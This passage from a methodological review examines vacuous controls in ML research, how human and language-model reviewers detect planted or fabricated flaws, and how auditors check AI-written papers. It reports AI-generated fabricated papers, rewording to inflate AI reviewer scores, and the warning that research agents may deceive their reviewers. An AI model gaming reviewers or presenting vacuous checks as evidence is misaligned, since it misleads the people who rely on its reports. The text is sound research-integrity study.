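As Philipp points out, the second result is weaker evidence than the first, because the agents had designed the check to catch those seven forms. Another part of the study shows that a fix for a known attack can miss variants of it. After a first repair to the code that prints verdicts, a reviewer from outside the system found two new variants of the original attack that still worked. The vacuity check also can't detect a test that runs and makes a real comparison but never reaches the code in question. Philipp's study, like Hill's, has one author and measures the author's own system.

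### When no clean control exists

Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend negative controls but warn of three problems with them. The most serious is that a clean control may be impossible to build. In the invented example, anger shows in what customers write, so the team can't remove it from a message while keeping every word. The team can only build imperfect controls, such as directions for shouting, negative vocabulary and requests for refunds. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest using the agreement among several such controls to bound how often a false claim would pass. This works best if the controls have different weaknesses, since controls that share a flaw will give similar results because of it.

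A control can also contain the cue that it should exclude. If a reconstructed picture of a dog has to be matched to one of several candidates and the others all show buildings, a system can succeed by detecting the category alone. The team's cheerful messages could have a similar flaw, because some may read as sarcastic when typed in capitals. The shouting direction would then also represent anger, and a true claim might fail the test. A simple way to check would be to ask people to rate the mood of those messages.

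The third problem is that a false-pass rate measured on one test population may not hold for another. The rate may be 10% on new messages from the same customers and much higher on messages from another company. Researchers should report what kind of false claim they tested and on what data.

### Checking the checks

Any check on a check could itself be vacuous, and Hill's study supports this concern. Seven of Hill's own tools or procedures appeared to succeed while measuring nothing, and four of these failures occurred in tools built to find vacuous passes. In one, a script printed that the verifier had refused all 16 doctored submissions, but the verifier had never started, and the script treated any error as a refusal. In another, the deletion tool scored 119 out of 119 because two tests were already failing before it deleted anything. The test run therefore failed after every deletion,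 and the tool counted each failure as a catch.

Knowing about the problem doesn't prevent it either. While writing the paper about his nine cases, Jeon removed identifying material from a repository but left it in an earlier version that was already online. He had built a tool to prevent this, but it inspected only new changes.

This is a good reason not to trust a check just because its author understands vacuity, but it is still worth checking, because an extra check can help without being perfect. Suppose a control silently breaks 10% of the time, and a test of the control misses 10% of those breakdowns. Then only 1% of runs contain an unnoticed breakdown. The calculation assumes that the test is no more likely to fail when the control does, and someone who writes both may well have the same blind spots each time.

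Simple tests with known answers are the best place to stop the regress of checking each check with another. Hill's deletion tool now runs only if every test passes on the unaltered verifier and the number of refusals matches the number expected. The first condition would have prevented the false perfect score. Before the second was added, merging four refusals into one would have reduced the total from 143 to 140 and made the remaining ones look better tested than they were. Hill also recommends operations that stop with an error when they find nothing to do. A text replacement that found no match once left old results in the paper's abstract without warning.

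### Cost and strictness

Some of these tests need very little compute. Hill's tool, for example, tried 143 deletions in under six minutes on an Apple M4 computer. Fine-tuning 40 copies of a model takes much more. For a very large model, a team would probably have to use smaller relatives, and their pass rates might not hold for the large model. A reasonable compromise is to measure the rates once for a method that many papers will use, and to fine-tune only a few copies of each new model.

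A stricter control isn't always a better one. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that demanding tests also reject more true claims, so researchers should look for the design with the highest likelihood ratio, not the lowest false-pass rate. Suppose the team in the invented example had tried three thresholds on its copies:

| Claim fails if the shouting direction's effect, relative to the original's, is at least | Passes, mood copies | Passes, shouting copies | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
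|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 |

The strictest threshold has the lowest false-pass rate, but a pass under it is weaker evidence than a pass under the middle threshold because so few true claims pass. In the extreme case, the null is so high that known positives fall below it. If the team chooses a threshold this way, it should measure the final rates on new copies, because picking the best of three is another form of selection.

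Vacuity warnings can also be excessive. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman observe that engineers find many warnings highly informative but others meaningless, and propose ranking them by importance. This is hard to reconcile with the IBM report that trivial validity always pointed to a real problem. Bacchiani's results suggest one way to rank the warnings. If every successful route avoids the trigger, the vacuity comes from the environment, and there may be nothing to fix in the agent. If an equally good route would have exercised the rule, the evidence about the agent is incomplete.

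Strict controls reject some true claims, so a failed control shouldn't count as proof that the claim is false. Eftekharizadeh's standard allows only the conclusion "not established", since the model might hold the information in another layer or in a form the intervention couldn't reach. The measured rates allow a slightly stronger conclusion. In the invented example, a failure at the 50% threshold would lower a 50% belief in the claim to 14%, while one at the 10% threshold would lower it only to 46%.

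## Whether human and language-model reviewers notice

Fine-tuning 40 copies of a model can reveal whether a control is able to fail, but most reviewers have only the paper. A vacuous control looks like a good one there, because the number is correct, the control is present and the description is accurate. Checking the paper for mistakes won't reveal that the control could not have given a different result.

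Many ordinary errors are easier to find than a vacuous check because they contradict something else in the paper, such as a total that doesn't match its table. In the readiness study by Ben-Ami and colleagues, the layer-0 probe did score 0.500, as reported. A reader must suppose that the claim is false and work out the result again to see that the probe could not have scored anything else. A reader must do the same to see that a random direction could hardly have changed a model's behaviour.

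### Human reviewers

The evidence about human reviewers concerns major errors in general. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts in controlled studies have missed major errors and still recommended accepting the paper. It cites a 2022 survey of peer review by Nihar Shah, who also co-wrote *FLAWS*. This shows that such failures happen, but not how often, and vacuous controls may well be harder to spot than the errors in those studies.

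Published papers provide some indirect evidence. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker from GPT-5, ran it on papers from three leading machine-learning venues, and examined 316 mistakes it reported in 60 of them. They confirmed 263 and judged 86 serious enough that they might change a result or mislead a reader. Peer reviewers had presumably missed most of the confirmed mistakes, although authors may have introduced a few after review. The 60 papers weren't typical, because the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake in each. The count also doesn't give a detection rate, since nobody knows how many other mistakes the reviewers caught before publication.

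Whether a reviewer notices a problem also depends on who the reviewer is. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at the NeurIPS conference suggesting that about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. Xi and colleagues cite evidence that people may assess each criterion less well when they assess several at once. A reviewer who has to judge novelty, clarity and significance may have little attention left to check whether a control in an appendix could have failed.

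### Errors planted in whole papers

Researchers have tested language models more systematically. Xi and colleagues took papers accepted in 2025 at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 insert an error that invalidates one of a paper's main claims. This produced 713 altered papers with one planted error each. The team then asked five models to list passages that might contain an error, starting with the most likely. GPT 5 did best, with the planted error among its top three passages in 19.2% of the papers and among its top ten in 39.1%. The other four models had it among their top ten in 19.8 to 35.2% of the papers.

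Ten guesses per paper is generous. If GPT 5 listed ten passages for every paper and at most one of them pointed to the planted error, then about 4% of its passages did. Some of the others may have pointed to real mistakes that were already in the papers, but a human reviewer would still have to read all ten.

In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted more errors in each paper, with an average of over ten left after quality checks. In a single pass over altered versions of 46 papers, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors, partly because it reported more problems than other models. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, was 40.6%, which implies that roughly a third of its reports matched a planted error. When GPT-5 read each section separately, with notes on the whole paper for context, it found about 62% of the errors.

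To measure their checker's detection rate, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in 15 copies of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them. It did best on mathematical errors (66.7%) and worst on incorrect cross-references (53.8%). These percentages don't show how the checker ranks against the models in the other two studies, because the planted errors and the number of guesses differ.

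Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. SPOT, a benchmark that Son and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this problem by using 91 real errors in 83 papers, drawn from author retractions and public criticism. But Xi and colleagues point out that a retracted paper may contain errors besides the one that led to its retraction. If a model reports a different error, researchers can't easily tell whether it is real or a false alarm.

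People usually ask a model for a review, not a list of errors. Xi and colleagues describe a 2023 study of 13 papers, each with a planted error, in which GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked for a review but did better when asked specifically to look for them. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested full reviews by altering the research logic of nearly 150 papers and measuring whether automatic reviewers then paid more attention to soundness. The reviewers did poorly on this test.

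### What happens with sound papers

A reviewer that objects to every paper catches every planted error, so researchers also need its false-alarm rate on sound papers.

All 713 papers in *FLAWS* contain a planted error, so the 39.1% is only a detection rate. Tu and colleagues report what share of a model's findings match planted errors, but they caution that the rest aren't necessarily false alarms, because even good papers have real problems. Bianchi and colleagues checked individual reports themselves and found that 83.2% were correct. The mistakes were supposed to have a clear right answer, which leaves less room for bias in that checking.

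Their checker is much less informative about whole papers. It reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published papers, or 99.2%. This may be accurate, since most long papers probably contain a wrong cross-reference or a typo in a formula. But because nearly every paper gets this result, it can't be used to tell good papers from bad ones.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured both rates directly in *BadScientist*. They had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, using tactics such as exaggerated gains, selective comparisons and polished statistics. They then gave three models 50 of these papers and 50 real conference submissions, and asked which were fabricated. The models also wrote a normal review in one version of the test, but only had to detect fabrication in the other.

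| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Belief in fabrication after a flag, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, detection only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 1.2 | 54% |
| o3, with a review | 81.6% | 44.9% | 1.8 | 65% |
| o4-mini, detection only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 0.9 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 2.0 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1, with a review | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined | no flags |

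A flag from the detector is almost no evidence of fabrication, even though it caught 98.0% of the fabricated papers. Its clean verdicts are rare but more informative. It cleared one fabricated paper and eight real ones, so a clean verdict lowers a 50% belief in fabrication to 11%, although nine papers are too few to give a reliable figure. GPT-4.1 had the highest likelihood ratio despite catching only 24% of the fabricated papers, but that ratio is also uncertain because it comes from 12 flagged fabrications and 6 flagged real papers. When GPT-4.1 also wrote a review, it flagged nothing, as a null agent would, and still scored 50% accuracy.

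Reviewers that notice a problem don't always reject the paper. Depending on the tactic, o3 gave an acceptable score to between 26% and 52% of the fabricated papers in which it had raised an integrity concern. Jiang and colleagues also set a threshold at which the three models together would accept about 32% of real submissions. At that threshold, the models accepted 67.0% of the fabricated papers that exaggerated their gains, about twice the rate for real submissions. At a looser threshold, they accepted 82.0% of these fabricated papers.

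Dycke and Gurevych compared each altered paper with its original, which is another way to account for false alarms. The original is a matched control, so a reviewer that complains about soundness in every paper shows no difference between the two versions and gets no credit.

Even complete agreement among models is hard to interpret without a sound paper for comparison. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a paper on recognising gestures from a drone. The paper reported about 99% accuracy on footage of six people, with 90% of the data used for training and 10% for testing. Varga argues that the same people must have appeared in both parts, so the gesture recogniser may have learned to recognise individuals. He asked each model whether the results were free from data leakage, and all six found leakage. They were probably right, because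 the argument about the split is strong. But the prompt named the flaw, and models that always answer "leakage" would have given the same result. Testing them on a similar paper that kept different people in the two parts would show whether they do this.

Reviews from six models also count as fewer than six independent reviews. On the papers Baumann and colleagues tested, scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

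### Choosing the sounder of two experiments

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether reviewers can recognise a vacuous control. The researchers used language models to reconstruct experiment proposals from prominent papers at three leading conferences, then made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changed only 2% of the text. A model reads both versions and chooses the sounder one, then repeats the choice with the order reversed. It gets credit only if it is right both times, so guessing scores 25%. Since one version is always sounder, a model can't score well by objecting to everything.

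Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it agreed to judge, or 73.5% if refusals count as errors. The order often changed older models' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual judgments, but in both orders for only 43% of the pairs.

These scores may understate what the models can do. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. They also had people with graduate training in machine learning review a sample, and estimated from those reviews that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. If a perfect judge got all of these right and half of the others, it would score 93%.

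However, a reviewer doesn't normally have a sound version of a flawed paper to compare it with. When the models rated each proposal separately on a scale from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher rating 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower on this test than when it saw both versions together.

A rough calculation shows how little a low rating would then reveal. Suppose the ratings of sound and flawed proposals follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are d standard deviations apart. For independent ratings, the probability that a sound proposal gets the higher one is

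Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 0.688 gives a d of about 0.69. A threshold halfway between the two averages would flag 64% of flawed proposals and 36% of sound ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and raises a 50% belief in a flaw to 64%. The true ratio is probably lower. The two versions of a proposal share almost all their text, which makes their ratings easier to tell apart than those of two unrelated proposals.

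Models often failed even though they could identify the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues examined 8,781 cases in which a model chose correctly when the two versions were shown in one order and incorrectly when they were swapped. In 85.5% of these cases, the model identified the planted flaw and explained why it mattered when it chose correctly. When models chose the flawed version, they sometimes dismissed the flaw as standard practice, repeated the proposal's own justification or treated extra detail as a sign of rigour. The same habits would probably lead models to favour vacuous controls, since comparing a learned direction with a random one is standard practice and a paper can describe the comparison in great detail.

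On a set of 896 harder pairs, models did better when told that one version contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind. This suggests that asking a reviewer whether each control could have failed might also help. Every pair did contain a flaw, so these hints couldn't cause false alarms, but they might with single papers. When Jiang and colleagues added a fabrication check to the normal review, the share of papers in which o3 raised an integrity concern rose from 50.6% to 84.0%. The three models together also accepted more papers, 44.0% instead of 28.0%.

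*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested broader judgement with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the model runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing. The labels record which proposal researchers preferred overall, so a model could disagree with them and still be good at spotting a particular flaw.

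### Where vacuous controls fit among the planted errors

Reviewers could detect vacuous controls much less often than they detect faults overall. Researchers would need to count vacuous controls separately to find out, but most of the categories in these studies are too broad or concern other faults.

Xi and colleagues didn't use a fixed list of types for their planted errors. Bianchi and colleagues sorted mistakes by whether they appear in a table or figure, in mathematics, in a cross-reference or in the text. They also told the checker not to comment on experimental design choices, which they considered subjective. A checker that follows this instruction should not flag a control that can't fail, so a report with no errors is almost no evidence that a paper's controls can fail.

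Tu and colleagues used eight categories of error and found that models detected explicit inconsistencies, logical flaws and missing disclosures more readily than subtle overclaiming. Presenting a vacuous control as evidence is a form of overclaiming, and it need not contradict anything else in the paper. It is therefore probably one of the harder errors to detect, though this is inferred from the categories rather than measured.

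One tactic in *BadScientist* adds tidy ablations, error bars and precise p-values to make a paper look rigorous, as a vacuous control can. At least one of the three reviewer models raised an integrity concern about 31.8% of these papers, and together the models accepted 53.5% of them at the stricter threshold. The statistics in these papers were invented, though, unlike those from a vacuous control.

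*Tampered ML* has the most relevant categories. In a "blocked mechanism" flaw, the edit removes the situation in which the mechanism under test would be useful, so the experiment can't show whether it works. For example, a memory system might be tested on conversations too short to need one. Such a test is vacuous because the result would be nearly the same whether or not the memory worked. Two other categories, "degenerate comparison" and "circular evaluation", are also close to vacuous checks. Ebadian and colleagues chart accuracy separately for each category, and stronger models generally did better than weaker ones in all of them. But the flaws concern whether an experiment supports its claim, and a paper can include a vacuous control alongside a good experiment, as the readiness study did. Accuracy on blocked mechanisms is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model would notice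 a vacuous control.

A direct test could use pairs of papers that differ only in a control. One version of the readiness study would report the layer-0 probe on the last token, which has to score 0.500, and the other would report it on the image tokens. Each reviewer would read one version, and researchers would count objections to the control. If 30% of reviewers objected to the vacuous control and 25% to the discriminating one, an objection would be only weak evidence that a control was vacuous, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the rates were 30% and 3%, the ratio would be 10, though reviewers would still miss most of the vacuous controls.

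### Rewording a paper to raise its score

Rewording a paper without changing its experiments is a useful negative control for a reviewer, because the evidence stays the same. Baumann and colleagues ran this test on 60 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, in 2026. They gave a language model each paper's source text and an AI-written review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. No one ran new experiments or checked the result. Across 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, rewriting raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and cost about $0.25 per paper.

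Part of this increase could be legitimate, since an overall score may reward clear writing as well as sound experiments. But the rewrites also used emphatic words such as "strong" and "robust" more often. Some of the larger edits added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, which should have lowered the scores. One of the four prompts included an instruction to try to manipulate the reviewer, but scores rose with the ordinary prompts too.

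The AI reviewers also repeated themselves from paper to paper. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers. The question may be reasonable for a particular paper, but asking it regardless of the experiment does not show that the reviewer noticed a flaw. Asking for more controls in every review would not show this either.

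## What auditors who can open the code catch

An auditor with the code can run a control in a case where the claim is false, while a reviewer who has only the paper has to imagine the result. The auditor can swap in an untrained model, or plant a fault as in mutation testing, and see whether the control's result changes.

Most code audits check whether the numbers in the paper match the code and the result files. This tests *consistency*, which is easier to check than *relevance*, or whether the numbers are evidence for or against the claim. A vacuous control easily passes a consistency test. For example, the layer-0 probe in the readiness study would score 0.500 on every rerun.

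### Code that reproduces the numbers but not the method

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how much a successful rerun shows. They built ReAgent, a system that audits papers written by AI agents. It first compares each paper's claims with its code without running anything (a static check), then runs the experiments and compares the results with the reported numbers. They tested it on 96 code repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system, after excluding 92 others that lacked a report, code, data or a trained model.

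Of the 96 repositories, 33 reproduced the reported numbers, but in 8 of those the code didn't match the paper's claims. One paper, for example, credited a lower error to one technique when its code used another. ReAgent's static check caught 7 of these 8 cases.

Overall, 28 repositories had code that conflicted with the paper and 68 did not. The reported results reproduced for 8 of the 28 (29%) and 25 of the 68 (37%). A successful rerun therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which would raise the probability that the code matches the paper from 50% to 56%.

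Shen and colleagues also ran the static check with two other auditors, Codex (a general-purpose coding agent) and their adaptation of an audit that Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah published in 2025. All three auditors used the language model GPT-5.4. The counts below follow from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Auditor | Flagged, code conflicts with paper | Flagged, no conflict | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Belief in a conflict after a flag, starting from 50% |
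|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Adapted 2025 audit | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 | 1.03 | 51% |

Access to the code is not enough, since flags from two of the three auditors were no evidence of a conflict. The 2025 audit looks for faults such as data leakage, so this result is weak evidence of how well it does its original job. To set the correct answers, three Claude models proposed possible conflicts, and three of the paper's authors, who developed ReAgent, decided which were real.

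ReAgent mainly tests consistency, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a repository can pass even if its experimental design is inappropriate. A few of the faults they looked for concern relevance. Seven repositories leaked test data or labels into training or tuning, and one had its results written into the code. Hard-coded results would be the same however well the method worked, and a rerun would reproduce them perfectly.

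### Five drafts whose numbers all reproduced

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, let an AI agent choose its own research questions, run the studies on public data and write five papers. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed each first draft with access to the code, the records and the plans the agent had committed before its experiments. As evidence that such access matters, Fujimura cites a 2025 study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, which found that faults like data leakage and misused metrics are far easier to detect from logs and code than from the paper alone.

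The reviewer reran all five studies, reproduced the reported numbers and gave every draft 5 out of 5 for verifiability. For one draft, the regenerated paper was identical to the original down to the last byte. Its main objections were about what the numbers meant:

| Subject | Main objection to the first draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting one-year changes in tree cover | The corrections under test had little to correct, so their null effect was largely predictable | Reports no consistent improvement from the corrections |
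| Chance that several places exceed a temperature threshold together | Much of the result followed from exact mathematical properties of a set of 50 forecasts | States that the result depends on those properties |
| Changes in crop diversity | The same database supplied the truth and the audit labels | States that it treats the labels as perfectly repeatable |
| Mapping small wetlands | The abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions with different results | Reports that the gain did not transfer reliably between mapping projects |
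| Matching wetlands with similar water regimes | Null controls changed the results as much as the real data did | Reports that the improvement was not established |

The last study tested whether satellite embeddings (vectors that summarise a year of images of a place) help to match wetlands when terrain and drainage are already known. The agent shuffled the embeddings and tried other random seeds as null controls, which could fail and did. It had written a rule beforehand for qualifying its claim if they failed, but it left the qualification out of the abstract. The reviewer rated this problem critical, the only one in the series to get that rating.

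The tree-cover study had a vacuous test. If there is little to correct, a good correction and a useless one both have almost no effect. A positive control would be to add a distortion of known size and check whether the correction removes it.

In the crop study, the agent compared revisiting the same places with visiting new ones. The simulated visits took their labels from the farmers' declarations that also served as the truth, so a visit could never produce a wrong label. Before the main experiments, another model had flagged the same kind of circularity in the agent's plan to calibrate and validate the method on a single map. The agent switched to the declarations but then used them in both roles.

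The agents accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part. They rewrote the abstracts, added the planned conditions they had omitted, and changed the main result of the wetland-matching paper to "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established". These revisions made the claims fit the evidence better but didn't always improve the tests. The final crop paper, for example, still doesn't measure errors in field visits. The reviewer did not check the final versions.

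Screening the questions in advance didn't prevent the problem either. In 13 earlier development runs, the most common leading objection was that the main result followed from definitions or from how the data were produced. Fujimura then told the agent to check its candidate questions for this, but the reviewer still raised similar objections to the tree-cover and temperature papers. Two other AI models later read only the final papers and judged the main answer partly predictable from the design in 19 of 20 reviews, which is too uniform a result to distinguish better designs from worse ones.

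The study is good evidence that a paper can reproduce perfectly and still contain an uninformative test. It doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody planted faults or counted the ones the reviewer missed. All the graders were AI models, and the study covered only five papers. The reviewer also reran the agent's own code, so any bug in that code would have been reproduced too.

### Errors planted in research records

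*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that saves a record of every step, which an *audit agent* can search. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and used Claude models to plant errors in 25 of them. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false claims, and repeated this with five different selections of claims. The model's F1 score was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the report.

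An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would catch every false one and be right half the time, for an F1 of 0.667. That is well below the score of 0.965 and well above the score of 0.268. The low score may partly reflect caution, because the auditor could answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss.

All the planted errors made the report disagree with the record, for example by inflating an effect or inventing a validation step. The experiment therefore measures whether reports match the record, and Queen and colleagues say it doesn't measure scientific correctness. In a case closer to vacuous checks, they took a report by an ordinary coding agent and deleted its warning that the agent had used the same validation set to choose a model and to evaluate it. Choosing the best of ten equally good models this way inflates the chosen model's score by about 1.5 standard errors on average, if the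 errors in the ten scores are independent.

All three auditors given this change missed it. The evidence was in the records but scattered across separate experiments. This is only one claim, and the auditors also missed some changed numbers. In a report by another system, only 3 of 6 auditors noticed that a figure had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%.

Queen and colleagues then gave eight people an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper on proteins. Language models had proposed the errors, and the team had dropped the easiest and the nearly impossible ones, leaving 36. Four participants had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the full records and an audit agent.

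The group without AI reported 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. The group with an audit agent reported 33, of which 14 matched, and each person found 3.5 different planted errors on average. People working alone for an hour gained almost nothing from opening the code, and even those with the agent missed about 90% of the errors. The groups differed in both AI help and access to the records, so the study can't separate the two effects, though adding a third group with the code and an ordinary coding agent would help. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reports to the planted errors, and the team settled two disputed cases.

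Audit agents also helped the team find real faults of relevance. One traced a protein model's predictions to a download of held-out test data, so the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the later work with tighter restrictions. Another audit revealed that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names. A paper could report that analysis accurately and still reach a meaningless conclusion.

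Permission to run new analyses may be the most useful kind of access. DiscoveryAgent had found that a certain class of genes was rich in possible drug targets. An audit agent reran the analysis, adjusting for how thoroughly each gene had been annotated, and only the association with small-molecule drugs remained. The audit agents in the two experiments with planted errors could read the records but not rerun the research, so their detection rates don't measure what auditors can catch by running new analyses.

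### Audits designed to test relevance

*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an automated research system with a three-stage audit. The auditor normally comes from a different model family than the agent doing the research. In the first stage, it reads the evaluation code and looks for answer keys derived from a model's own outputs. If the key is the tested model's answers, that model gets full marks however bad it is. The auditor also looks for scores divided by a quantity that comes from the model's own predictions. If researchers divide every score by the model's highest score, for instance, the best result is always 1.

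These test relevance, as does the second stage, which checks whether the results support each claim. The third stage tests consistency by asking a fresh auditor to compare the numbers in the paper with those in the raw files.

Yang and colleagues haven't measured how many faults this audit catches. Their evidence is one overnight run on one paper. The system ran more than 20 experiments and removed some unsupported claims, and an internal AI reviewer's score for the paper rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. They warn that an agent may try to deceive its reviewer to get a higher score, so the increase is weak evidence that the paper improved.

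The Discovery Certification Protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests relevance more directly, by checking whether an agent needed its experiments to reach its result. As a blind baseline for the whole research process, fresh agents get the same model, starting information and budget, but not the original agent's history or any new measurements. If any of them comes close enough to the original score, the claim fails.

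In one test, an agent had to fill in a table showing how well 16 versions of a data-analysis program worked on measurements of yachts. It scored 0.768, so a blind agent needed 0.718 to refute the claim. The best of 96 blind agents scored 0.464. With no successes in n independent attempts, the 99% upper bound on a blind agent's chance of success is

1 − 0.01^(1/n),

which is 4.7% when n is 96. None of 96 blind agents succeeded on a second dataset either.

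The gap is partly a result of the design. The original agent's table contained ten true values, two supplied at the start and eight that it had chosen to measure. The blind agents had only the two supplied values. They could still have succeeded if general knowledge were enough to predict the rest, so the test isn't vacuous, but it mostly shows that an agent completes the table more accurately when it has measured some of the values. Comparing scores on the six values that nobody had measured would be a better test of what the agent inferred.

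The positive controls on these datasets are also weak. The agents passed all 45, but each control only required them to copy a marker from a file and submit it. Passing shows that they could read and write files, but not that they could find a solution if one existed. A packing problem used during development is better evidence that the test can fail, because a blind agent found two solutions that beat the threshold.

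An optional part of the protocol compares truthful experimental feedback with uninformative messages. With truthful feedback, 9 of 30 new attempts reached the target on the yacht data and 16 of 30 did on the second dataset. None did with uninformative messages. The protocol still returned "inconclusive" for both datasets, because the estimated effects were too imprecise and neither negative control was clean. Ning and colleagues collected all the records themselves, and no outside body has certified the results.

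### Where expert graders differed from AI self-review

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by experts who knew the research question well. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. An author of each original paper graded the agent's version and rejected it. These were reviews of the finished papers, not audits of the code.

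The AI reviewer that the agents consulted had already raised most of the same faults. When one agent trained models to adopt a harmless tone and reported that they took no harmful actions, the reviewer recognised that the test was nearly vacuous and called it "close to definitional". But the reviewer listed the most serious faults beside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

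The study used only two papers, both poor, so it can't show whether the AI reviewer would have accepted a good one. The experts also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way.

One of the experts, David Africa, raised two objections about whether a test could have failed. The agent had fine-tuned models on text typical of a personality trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. Africa called this potentially circular, because the training could raise the count even if the model had learned little except the vocabulary. The AI reviewer had also questioned the word lists, but because it doubted that a fixed list could measure verbosity rather than topic.

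Africa also objected that the agent had compared its trait directions, which were changes in the model's weights, only with random perpendicular ones. He wanted a comparison with the change produced by fine-tuning on general instructions, which would share whatever effects all fine-tuning has. Kirgis and colleagues leave this objection out of their comparison of the reviews, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewer noticed the problem too. The agent had computing resources left when it finished, so it could probably have run the better control.
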